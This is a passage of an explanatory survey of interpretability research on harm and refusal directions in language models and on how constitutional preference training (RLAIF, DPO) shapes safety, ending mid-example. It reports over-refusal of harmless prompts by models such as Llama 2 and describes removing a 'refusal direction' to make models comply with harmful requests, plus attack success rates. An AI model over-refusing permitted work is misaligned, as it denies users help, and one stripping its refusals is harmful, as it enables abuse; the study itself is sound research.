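# Does a language model's internal representation of harm match its preference-trained safety behaviour?

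## The question and the concepts behind it

Large language models generate text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to help with ordinary requests and refuse dangerous ones. Much of this safety training uses pairs of responses with the better one labelled, often by another model that applies written rules. Researchers have also found numerical signals inside these models that differ between harmful and harmless text. Safety training often works roughly through these signals, so that a model refuses a request because its internal harm signal is high, but researchers can measure cases where it does not.

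The question "how do I kill the lights in my room?", adapted from an example in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), is harmless and shares only a verb with a harmful request. Asking whether a model "thinks" the question is harmful is shorthand for asking about its internal state, which can differ from what its output suggests. Models refuse some requests even though their internal states for those requests resemble those for harmless ones.

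Refusals of this kind used to be common. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from them by small edits, such as asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, running with its original system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, it declined to explain how to hurt anyone "in a video game or in real life". The refusal mentions the game, so the model had registered the context somewhere but still refused. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model tested. A low refusal rate is therefore no evidence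 that a model can distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. These figures are illustrations from 2023 models.

### Activations and directions

To find out what a model registers, researchers look at the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector:

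$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the vector for one token after layer $l$. The attention term $\text{Attn}^{l}$ brings in information from that token and the ones before it, and the multi-layer perceptron term $\text{MLP}^{l}$ processes each token's vector separately. The running sum is the *residual stream*, and its values at a given layer and token are *activations*. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each vector has about 4,000 entries. Because layers add to the stream, what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

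A *direction* is a vector in a model's activation space along which some property of the text varies. Finding one requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for models with published weights. Most of the evidence on whether harm signals match behaviour therefore comes from open-weight models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, and it may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

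The simplest way to find a direction is the *difference of means*. If activations had two entries instead of 4,000, three harmful requests might give (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), with mean (5, 2), and three harmless requests might give (1, 2), (2, 0) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 1). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives (3, 1), which is a *harm direction* for requests. A request's score is the sum of its activation's entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of (3, 1). The harmful requests score 13, 18 and 20, and the harmless ones score 5, 6 and 10.

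*Cosine similarity* compares two directions by dividing the sum of their entry-by-entry products by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction). If the difference of means between refused and answered requests were (1, 3), its cosine with the harm direction (3, 1) would be 6/10, or 0.6. If it were (−1, 3), the cosine would be 0, and a high harm score would have no bearing on the refusal score. In 4,000 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a small cosine can exceed chance when the directions have little in common. This report uses *match* and *mismatch* for agreement and disagreement between two directions, or between a direction and behaviour, because the more usual word, "alignment", already means something else in AI safety.

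### Testing a direction

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether it can predict a property from them. Scoring by the difference of means gives one of the crudest probes, and logistic regression is a common alternative. The usual measure of success is *AUROC*, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

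In the toy example, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, so AUROC is 1. This overstates how well the probe works, because the direction was computed from the same six requests. If we add a new harmless request, the one about the lights, with activation (5, 0), it scores 15, which is higher than one of the harmful requests. Eleven of the twelve harmful–harmless pairs are then in the right order, and AUROC drops to 0.92. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, a classifier can separate almost any two groups it was fitted to, so it should be judged only on held-out examples.

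A high AUROC shows that the information is present. It doesn't show that the model uses it. For that, researchers intervene. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + r$$

Adding $r = (3, 1)$ to the harmless mean (2, 1) gives (5, 2), exactly the harmful mean. *Ablation* removes a direction:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} h$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1 and $\hat{r}^{\top}h$ is the amount of $h$ that lies along it. Ablating (3, 1) sends both means to the same point, (−0.1, 0.3), so the average difference between the groups is gone. If the model's behaviour changes under either operation, the direction has some causal role in that behaviour. If nothing changes, the probe may have found a by-product.

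### From a written principle to a training label

A *written principle* is a natural-language rule, such as "choose the less harmful response", that developers use to produce preference labels. A set of them is a *constitution*. The method that made the idea widely known comes from the AI company Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They began with a supervised stage, in which a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers and a fresh model then trained on the rewrites. The labels come from the stage after that:

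1. Give the assistant a prompt meant to provoke harmful output, and sample two responses.
2. Show the prompt and both responses to a separate *feedback model*, together with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, as a multiple-choice question with options (A) and (B).
3. Read off the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the two options, and rescale them to sum to one. If (A) gets 0.06 and (B) gets 0.54, the label is 0.1 against 0.9.
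4. Train a preference model, which gives any response a score, on these labels mixed with human labels for helpfulness.
5. Train the assistant by reinforcement learning to produce responses that score well.

Bai and colleagues generated 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in this way. Graded labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. Preference training whose labels come from a model judging responses against written principles is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF.

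During this stage, the assistant learns from many verdicts rather than from the principle itself, and each verdict depends on how the feedback model interprets the principle's wording. One of the 16 principles consists of the question "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" and an instruction to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say. The resulting label mixes harm with manners, and nobody can tell afterwards which of the two decided a given pair. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested a single, far broader principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and found that the largest models generalised from it to harmless behaviour, though detailed lists still gave finer control over particular harms.

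Large developers now combine the 2022 recipe with other training methods. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains the values Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic reports that Claude uses the document to construct synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training that combines documents about the constitution, demonstrations of responses that follow it, and reinforcement learning. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, and acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no single method teaches everything in it. Experiments on preference labels alone are therefore relevant to only one part of how large developers train their models.

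### What preference training optimises

Preference training needs a rule that connects scores to labels. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

The left side is the probability that the label favours response $y_1$ over response $y_2$ to the prompt $x$. The function $r$ gives each response a numerical reward, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap in reward, $r_1 - r_2$. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

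The older procedure fits $r$ to the labels and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the model's reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut. The model that does best under that penalised objective has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

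The awkward term $Z(x)$, which normalises the probabilities, depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that involves no separate reward model. This is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

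- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Each item holds a prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the dispreferred response $y_l$.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before preference training.
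- $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the log-ratios for $y_w$ and $y_l$. Each is positive if training has made that response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for drift.

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training makes the preferred response 7.4 times as likely as it was (a log-ratio of 2) and the other response a twentieth as likely (a log-ratio of −3). The input to $\sigma$ is then 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is 0.47. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

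The formula has no term for harm or for activations, so any internal change that widens the gap between $y_w$ and $y_l$ lowers the loss, whether it involves a harm direction or stock phrases of apology. The reward in reinforcement learning doesn't determine the internal change either. When Bai and colleagues trained their models for too long, the models began adding boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative prompts.

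### Harm in the request, harm in the response, and refusal

Much of the confusion on this subject comes from treating three properties as one. The made-up cases below pull them apart.

| Request | Response | Harm in request | Harm in response | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill the lights? | Use the wall switch | No | No | No |
| How do I kill the lights? | I can't help with killing | No | No | Yes |
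| How do I get into my neighbour's wifi? | Working instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
| How do I get into my neighbour's wifi? | Why that is a bad idea, and how to ask for a guest password | Yes | No | Partly |
| What can I mix to clean my bath? | A recipe that gives off toxic gas | No | Yes | No |

The labels in Constitutional AI apply to responses. Bai and colleagues count a response as harmful if it hurts the user or helps the user hurt others. But most published harm directions come from requests, and these may not match directions that come from responses. Any claim about a harm direction should therefore state whether it concerns requests or responses.

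Developers have started to separate these properties in training too. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a method introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models learned to comply or refuse according to how harmful the request looked. GPT-5's training penalises responses in proportion to how severely they break the safety policy, and rewards safe responses for being helpful. OpenAI's example is a technical question about igniting fireworks, which could come from a display crew or from someone building a bomb. The older model o3 answered in full, while GPT-5 withheld the specifications and offered a checklist of what to ask the manufacturer. A model trained this way can respond safely without refusing, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of its safety.

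The *refusal direction* separates inputs a model refuses from inputs it answers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified it in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at each layer and each template token after the instruction, and kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a validation set. Ablating this direction made the models comply with harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a request for the health benefits of yoga.

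The groups in that procedure differ in harm, and the word "refusal" in the name is based on the effects of the interventions. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful instructions and answer nearly all plainly harmless ones, so harm and refusal almost always coincide in such data, and a difference of means cannot separate them. Separating them requires cases where they differ, such as harmless requests that a model refuses. Zhao and colleagues used such cases to extract a separate harm direction for requests.

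A single refusal direction is a simplification. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of capability, and reports a distinct direction for each. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, so the single direction remains a usable approximation for behaviour.

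### Three links between a rule and an action

**From principle to preference signal.** When a model judges responses by a written principle, its judgments vary along a direction in its activations, called the *principle direction*. If the principle concerns harm, this direction should match the harm direction for responses, but it could also partly reflect politeness or length. A linear model of RLAIF makes the comparison exact and adds a *generation direction*, which scores the responses that the untrained model tends to produce.

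A model trained on good preference labels can still learn the wrong lesson, because the loss constrains only the probabilities of responses. OpenAI gives this as one reason its models depart from the Model Spec, noting that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. To check how preference training changes a model internally, researchers compare its activations before and after training and see which directions changed.

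**From harm recognition to behaviour.** A model may have a clear internal signal that a request is harmful and still comply, or have no such signal and refuse. In either case, the labels and the harm signal can both be sound, and the fault can lie in how the model uses the signal.

Developers and users mostly see the result at the end of this chain, the *safety gain*. This is the fall in harmful output on held-out requests after preference training. It is reported with any change in wrongful refusals, because otherwise a model that refused every request would look like a complete success.

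## What models represent about harm before safety training

Developers normally build a chat model in stages. *Pretraining* on web pages, books and code produces a *base model*, which continues text and does not consistently refuse harmful requests. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains it to imitate example conversations, and preference training usually follows. If the base model already has a harm direction, these later stages could build on it; otherwise they would have to create one.

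### A harm direction in an untrained network

The Allen Institute for AI publishes *checkpoints*, copies of its OLMo models saved throughout training. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, a forum report they describe as exploratory, Maruyama and Pace studied 39 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The checkpoints start at random initialisation, before any training, and run through three stages of pretraining to the base, SFT, DPO and final Instruct models. They all come from one training run of one model, so the findings would need replication in other runs and models.

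The harmful requests came from BeaverTails, a dataset sorted by type of harm. Maruyama and Pace used its seven most common categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each had 1,000 training prompts and about 150 test prompts, with equal numbers of ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. At every checkpoint, they took the difference of means between each harmful category and the Alpaca prompts. They also computed a general harm direction from a balanced mix of all seven categories. They took every direction from layer 15, which had the best AUROC in the finished Instruct model.

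AUROC was already about 0.9 near random initialisation in all seven categories. It should have started near 0.5 and climbed as the model learned, because a network with random weights cannot have learned anything about harm.

The likely explanation is that the two sets of prompts use different words. Even an untrained model gives each token its own random vector, and its random layers mix these vectors without making them identical. If "steal" occurs in many financial crime prompts and in almost no Alpaca prompts, the difference of means will contain some of the vector for "steal", and any test prompt with that word will tend to score high. The probe then works as a word counter, and its AUROC mostly reflects how the vocabulary of the two datasets differs.

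To test this, Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword all the test prompts without changing their meaning, then scored them along the original directions. At early checkpoints, AUROC fell to roughly 0.6–0.8 in some categories. It should have fallen to 0.5 at initialisation, so some cue had survived the rewording. For violence and privacy, AUROC stayed near 1. Maruyama and Pace suggested in an earlier version of the paper that the model might capture these two categories more easily, but they note in the later version that a high score at initialisation can't reflect learning. The rewording instructions may have left a cue, because they required only the harmful prompts to match the training set in length and punctuation.

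A probe tested on ordinary held-out prompts would score an AUROC of about 0.9 on an early checkpoint of OLMo 3, but it would score about the same on a model with random weights. This undermines claims, based on such scores, that models recognise harm early in pretraining.

### Separating harm from wording

Probes of finished chat models have the same weakness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes exceeded 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, usually exceeded 95%. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something innocent but keep the sentence form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes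 classified only 8% to 37% of these innocent prompts correctly and called the rest malicious. When GPT-4o put the innocent prompts into other sentence forms, accuracy recovered to 83% to 100%.

The probes had evidently learned how malicious prompts are phrased. The model may still represent harm, because if every harmful prompt in the training data has a distinctive phrasing, a probe can identify them without using anything else in the activations.

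Maruyama and Pace reused these datasets to test whether their OLMo directions scored the harmful originals above innocent versions with the same sentence form. AUROC was near chance at random initialisation (about 0.5–0.7 in the earlier version of their paper) and rose fairly steadily over training. This is their best evidence that pretraining produces some representation of harm, though the rise could come largely from the model learning which words name dangerous things rather than understanding what a request is for. When they used innocent prompts with other sentence forms instead, AUROC was again high early in training.

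They also found that directions from step 1,000 or 10,000 work across pretraining but degrade on the post-trained models, while those from about step 80,000 onwards keep working. Directions from the finished model also separate harmful from harmless prompts at checkpoints from about step 80,000 onwards. So post-training doesn't seem to create the final directions from scratch. However, these comparisons used the original test prompts, and the timing may reflect the whole activation space stabilising, because the mean activation for harmless prompts shifted at the same points in training as the mean for harmful ones.

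A base model's representation of harm also depends on its pretraining data. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models and introduced safety data at different points. This data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain their dangers, example refusals and, in some runs, tags marking harmful text. The earlier they introduced the data, the better a probe separated safe from harmful web text, especially with the tags. A base model can therefore already have had a good deal of safety training.

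### How the seven categories relate

The seven category directions in OLMo 3 overlap but remain distinct at every checkpoint, so the model does not represent harm as a single property. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug abuse are close to one another and to the general harm direction. Discrimination and hate speech are further away, and privacy is clearly the furthest. Each category's distance from the general harm direction changes little after the first few thousand steps of pretraining.

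Maruyama and Pace conclude that the model has a shared harm component alongside components specific to each category. Some of the sharing comes from their method, which subtracts the same Alpaca mean to get every category direction. If the mean activations for violence, privacy and Alpaca were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two harm directions, which both start at the Alpaca mean, would then meet at 60°, a cosine of 0.5, even though violence would be no closer to privacy than to ordinary instructions. A positive cosine between two categories is therefore weak evidence that they share anything to do with harm. The broad pattern also appears at random initialisation, so shared vocabulary must explain part of it, and privacy may differ from the other categories only because of how BeaverTails words its privacy prompts.

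The harm directions changed most between the base model and SFT, and this change appeared in every category. Privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm. The directions from the SFT, DPO and Instruct models cluster tightly, so in this model preference training moved them much less than SFT did. Maruyama and Pace don't know how many training steps separate the base and SFT checkpoints. They also leave open whether the harm directions moved relative to other concepts or the whole activation space rotated.

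Maruyama and Pace used steering as a rough test of whether the directions affect behaviour. They added directions from six checkpoints to the activations of the finished Instruct model, which without steering refused about 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions.

- Directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to produce garbled text, and even after rescaling they didn't control refusal reliably.
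- From about step 100,000 of pretraining, small amounts changed the refusal rate modestly and predictably.
- With directions from the post-trained models, even a small positive amount could raise refusals sharply.

Subtracting a direction lowered refusals only modestly, which suggests that the harm signal is one of several inputs to refusal.

The test took place inside the Instruct model, after the large shift at SFT. A vector computed from the base model may point slightly the wrong way there, even if it worked well in the base model. The result therefore doesn't establish that the base model's harm representation was weaker.

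### Twelve small models, six ways to choose a direction

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compares 12 models from four families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. Each family includes a base model, an instruction-tuned model, and a copy of the instruction-tuned model with its weights edited to remove the refusal direction. The models have only 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, fewer than most in this field, though a further check on Qwen3.5 included models with up to 9 billion.

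A model produces one vector per token, so a probe for whole prompts must combine these vectors. Llorente-Saguer used *max-pooling*, which takes the highest value of each vector entry across all tokens, and then compared six ways of choosing a direction. Three of them learned from 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The last column of the table gives the share of harmful prompts caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

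| Method | Needs harmful examples | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | 0.975 | 71% |
| Direction optimised for a smoothed AUROC | Yes | 0.982 | 80% |
| Angle to an optimised direction | Yes | 0.962 | 61% |
| Main axis of variation among harmless prompts | No | 0.57–0.76 | At most 4% |
| Angle to the harmless mean | No | 0.51–0.77 | At most 1% |
| Random direction | No | 0.54–0.74 | At most 8% |

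The first three rows are averages over the 12 models, and the others are ranges. The first three methods have similar AUROCs, but their values in the last column differ enough to matter a great deal to anyone running a filter.

The four base models detected harm about as well as the four instruction-tuned ones. With the optimised direction, AUROC ranged from 0.970 to 0.987 for the base models and from 0.979 to 0.988 for the instruction-tuned ones. Removing refusal changed AUROC by at most 0.007 in the per-model results (the abstract gives 0.003), so detection doesn't depend on the model's ability to refuse.

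A difference-of-means direction from the base model also detected harmful prompts in the instruction-tuned model in three model families, with a loss of at most 0.010. The exception was Gemma-3, whose base and instruction-tuned directions were 73° apart. Using the base direction in the instruction-tuned model cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 75% to 18%. A direction fitted in the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 worked well, so the information was still present, but along a different direction.

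The OLMo results appear to show that harm directions exist before safety training, but this conclusion is tentative because the study has no untrained network or word-counting baseline for comparison. Llorente-Saguer did remove one superficial cue. AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts almost never do, so final punctuation alone had given an AUROC above 0.99.

The best evidence that the optimised directions detect more than harmful-sounding words comes from XSTest, which includes safe prompts about killing Python processes. The directions scored harmful prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, neither of which was used in fitting, above these safe prompts with an average AUROC of about 0.98. Wang and colleagues found that their own probes flagged 40–80% of the same safe prompts as harmful. The two results are compatible because AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe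 can score safe prompts above its fixed threshold and still score harmful prompts higher. Oddly, all three harmful datasets were easier to separate from XSTest than from Alpaca, although XSTest is meant to be the harder test. Sentence form may have helped here too, since XSTest consists mostly of questions and AdvBench of commands.

### Different readings, different directions

In the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer then compared two probe directions, one from max-pooling activations over the prompt's own tokens and one from the last token of the chat template. Both used the same layer and the same formatted prompts. Each gave an average AUROC of about 0.99, but the directions were about 73° apart (cosine 0.29). Removing the last-token direction changed AUROC by at most 0.02 for max-pooled activations but lowered it by 0.19 to 0.40 for last-token activations.

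Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to its protocol (the choice of tokens, pooling and prompt format), not a unique feature that the model computes with. The two directions could each capture part of one feature or reflect two separate features, and these measurements can't show which. Max-pooling may create part of the gap, because it combines entries from different tokens into a vector that the model never computed. Some of the gap may also be the difference between harm and refusal, because Arditi and colleagues built the last-token direction to control refusal.

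### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, divided harm much more finely, into 55 subconcepts such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They used finished chat models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their results are evidence about how many directions represent harm, but not about when those directions arise. For each subconcept, they trained a probe on ten harmful prompts and ten prompts from Alpaca, using the attention output at each layer.

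To count the independent directions, they stacked the 55 probe vectors into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the axes that account for most of the vectors' length. The *effective rank* is the smallest number of axes $K$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{55}\sigma_k^2} \ge 0.95$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the total squared length of the vectors along axis $k$. In Llama, $K$ was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last. If the 55 vectors were equally long, their average squared cosine with that single axis would be at least 0.95. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank also fell to 1, but only at a lower threshold.

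This looks like strong evidence for a single harm direction, much stronger than the OLMo geometry. But Alpaca again supplies the harmless examples for every probe, so the common axis may largely separate Alpaca from everything else. The remaining differences between the 55 vectors also don't correspond to kinds of harm. When Shah and colleagues grouped the vectors by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's broader categories no better than chance. At one layer, the weapons probe's highest-scoring words included "Talal", "Halifax" and "the", none of which is specific to weapons.

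They also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes still reached about 87% accuracy, compared with 90% before, and their vectors again lay mostly along one axis, roughly perpendicular to the original. The rank of 1 therefore describes the result of a single round of fitting, and the activations hold more usable information than that round captures. Llorente-Saguer ran a version of this test and found less information left over, with refitting giving an average AUROC of 0.60 with max-pooling and 0.78 at the last token.

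Shah and colleagues then intervened on the main axis. The unmodified Llama gave safe responses to 89% of the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench and scored 55% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ablating the main axis changed these scores to 91% and 60%, and ablating all 55 directions changed them to 91% and 51%, so neither improved safety much. Steering, which subtracted a multiple of the axis and kept the activation's length fixed, had a larger effect. When strong enough, it nearly eliminated harmful responses and only slightly lowered MMLU accuracy. It also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack that evolves its prompts over many rounds, from 94% to 50%. In Qwen, the same attack succeeded every time with or without steering.

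These results are hard to reconcile with those from OLMo 3, where subtracting a harm direction made refusals slightly rarer. Shah and colleagues didn't measure refusals but had a classifier judge whether responses were harmful, and a garbled answer can be classified as safe. MMLU wouldn't detect this loss of coherence, because the model only has to choose among options. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, so whether subtracting it moves activations away from harm depends on how the researchers oriented it.

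### How far "the harm direction" is singular

The number of harm directions varies with the model as well as the method. Zhao and colleagues compared harm directions for different risk categories and found them more distinct in newer models such as Qwen2 and Llama 3. How closely a prompt's activation aligns with a harm direction also depends on the layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) fits a separate direction at each layer and measures its cosine with the activation at the prompt's last token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine for harmful prompts stays near zero up to about layer 8, then rises through the middle layers and ends at about 0.4 or higher. For harmless prompts, it averages near zero throughout. Three other models of 7 or 8 billion parameters show the same pattern.

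"The harm direction" is a reasonable name for the result of one measurement, made with a given model, layer, token position, and set of harmful and harmless prompts. In that setting, a single direction usually captures most of what a linear probe can use. The name is misleading if it implies that any sound method would find the same direction, because two sound methods applied to the same layer of the same model gave directions 73° apart. A low cosine between a harm direction and another direction is therefore hard to interpret unless both come from the same protocol. All the directions in these studies also come from requests, except those from the web-text probes of Sam and colleagues.

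## How a written principle could select a direction: a linear model of AI feedback

A harm direction fitted to requests doesn't explain how a written principle changes a model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model can become safer by training on its own judgements of which response is better. Its only outside information about harm is the few words of the principle. This raises the question of why the model produced the worse response if it could already identify it as worse.

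In *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, Young (2026) proposes the *latent value hypothesis*. On this view, pretraining on internet text encodes human values as directions in the model's representations, but ordinary generation makes little use of them. A written principle activates those directions when the model judges responses, and training on the judgments connects the directions to what the model generates. Young formalizes this as a linear model and derives its consequences. The paper reports no new experiments, so it does not test whether its assumptions hold.

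### Three directions

The model represents giving response $y$ to prompt $x$ as a vector $h(x,y)$. Young suggests using the residual stream at some layer, averaged over token positions. Three assumptions then assign a direction to each of safety, generation and judgment. Angle brackets denote the dot product.

**Safety.** The true safety of a response is a linear function of its representation, plus noise:

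$$S(x,y) = \langle h(x,y), v^* \rangle + \varepsilon$$

The direction $v^*$ points from harmful responses towards safe ones, so it is the reverse of an ideal harm direction for responses. The noise $\varepsilon$ covers whatever the representation misses, such as harm that depends on context.

**Generation.** The log-probability that the untrained policy (the model before preference training) gives to a response is also linear:

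$$\log P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) = \langle h(x,y), w \rangle + g(x)$$

Here $w$ is the generation direction, and $g(x)$ depends only on the prompt and makes the probabilities sum to one. If one response scores 1 higher than another along $w$, the model is about 2.7 times as likely to produce it.

**Judgment.** A constitution $c$, which may be a single principle, produces preferences through its own direction $v_c$:

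$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(\langle h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2),\, v_c \rangle\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward $\langle h, v_c \rangle$. The length of $v_c$ sets how decisive the verdicts are, and its direction sets what they favour. A different principle would give a different $v_c$.

All three assumptions use the same $h$, so the judge and the model in training share the same representations and differ only in which direction they read.

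### From preferences to a new generation direction

Under the DPO objective, the best possible policy $\pi$ satisfies the relation between reward and probability that Rafailov and colleagues derived. With the untrained model as the reference and $\langle h, v_c \rangle$ as the reward, it becomes

$$\langle h, v_c \rangle = \beta \log \pi(y \mid x) - \beta \log P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \text{a term for the prompt}$$

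Dividing by $\beta$, rearranging and substituting the generation assumption gives

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \langle h,\, w + \lambda v_c \rangle + g'(x), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

where $g'(x)$ collects everything that depends only on the prompt. In this model, then, DPO moves the generation direction from $w$ to $w + \lambda v_c$. It adds the principle direction without removing anything, and a weaker penalty for drift (a smaller $\beta$) adds more of it.

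### The safety gain

To find out what this does to safety, take one prompt and write $r(y)$ for the reward $\langle h, v_c \rangle$. Training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\lambda r(y)}$ and rescales. When $\lambda$ is small, $e^{\lambda r}$ is close to $1 + \lambda r$, and the new probability is roughly

$$P_{\text{base}}(y)\,\big[1 + \lambda\,(r(y) - \bar r)\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward under the untrained policy. Responses with above-average reward become more likely, in proportion to how far above average they are. Expected safety therefore rises by $\lambda$ times the covariance of reward and safety. With the linear forms of both, this is

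$$\text{gain} \approx \lambda\, \langle \Sigma v_c,\, v^* \rangle$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the representations of the untrained policy's responses. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the entries of $h$, and its off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of entries vary together. For small $\lambda$, training on the principle improves safety exactly when $\langle \Sigma v_c, v^* \rangle$ is positive. If $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the representations vary equally in every direction, and the condition reduces to a positive cosine between $v_c$ and $v^*$.

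The derivation holds the prompt fixed. Over many prompts, $\Sigma$ is the average of the within-prompt covariances, because training only moves probability between responses to the same prompt. A direction therefore contributes nothing to the gain if it separates harmful requests from harmless ones but gives every response to a given request the same score. This matters because much of the evidence Young cites for linear safety, including the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, comes from comparing different requests.

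Young also assumes *whitened* representations, rescaled so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. If that rescaling uses pooled responses to many prompts, the variance within each prompt can still differ greatly between directions, so the whitening doesn't justify replacing the covariance with a cosine.

In an appendix, Young drops the assumption that safety is linear, then the assumption that judgment is linear, and the gain is still $\lambda$ times the covariance between the judge's score and true safety. This generality makes the formula more robust but weakens its support for the latent value hypothesis. The formula describes what happens when a policy shifts towards highly scored responses, so it would hold equally if the scores came from human judges or a word counter. Only the hypothesis about why a prompted model's score should covary with safety is specific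 to AI feedback.

### A helpful principle and a harmful one

Young illustrates the model in two dimensions, with safety along the first axis, $v^* = (1, 0)$. The generation direction $w = (0.1, 0.995)$ is almost perpendicular to safety, so the untrained policy barely favours safe responses over harmful ones. A helpful principle has the direction $(0.95, 0.31)$ and a harmful one has $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Adding each to $w$ with $\lambda = 1$ gives the new generation directions below. The odds row shows how many times as likely the model is to give the safer response as the other when the two differ only by one unit of safety.

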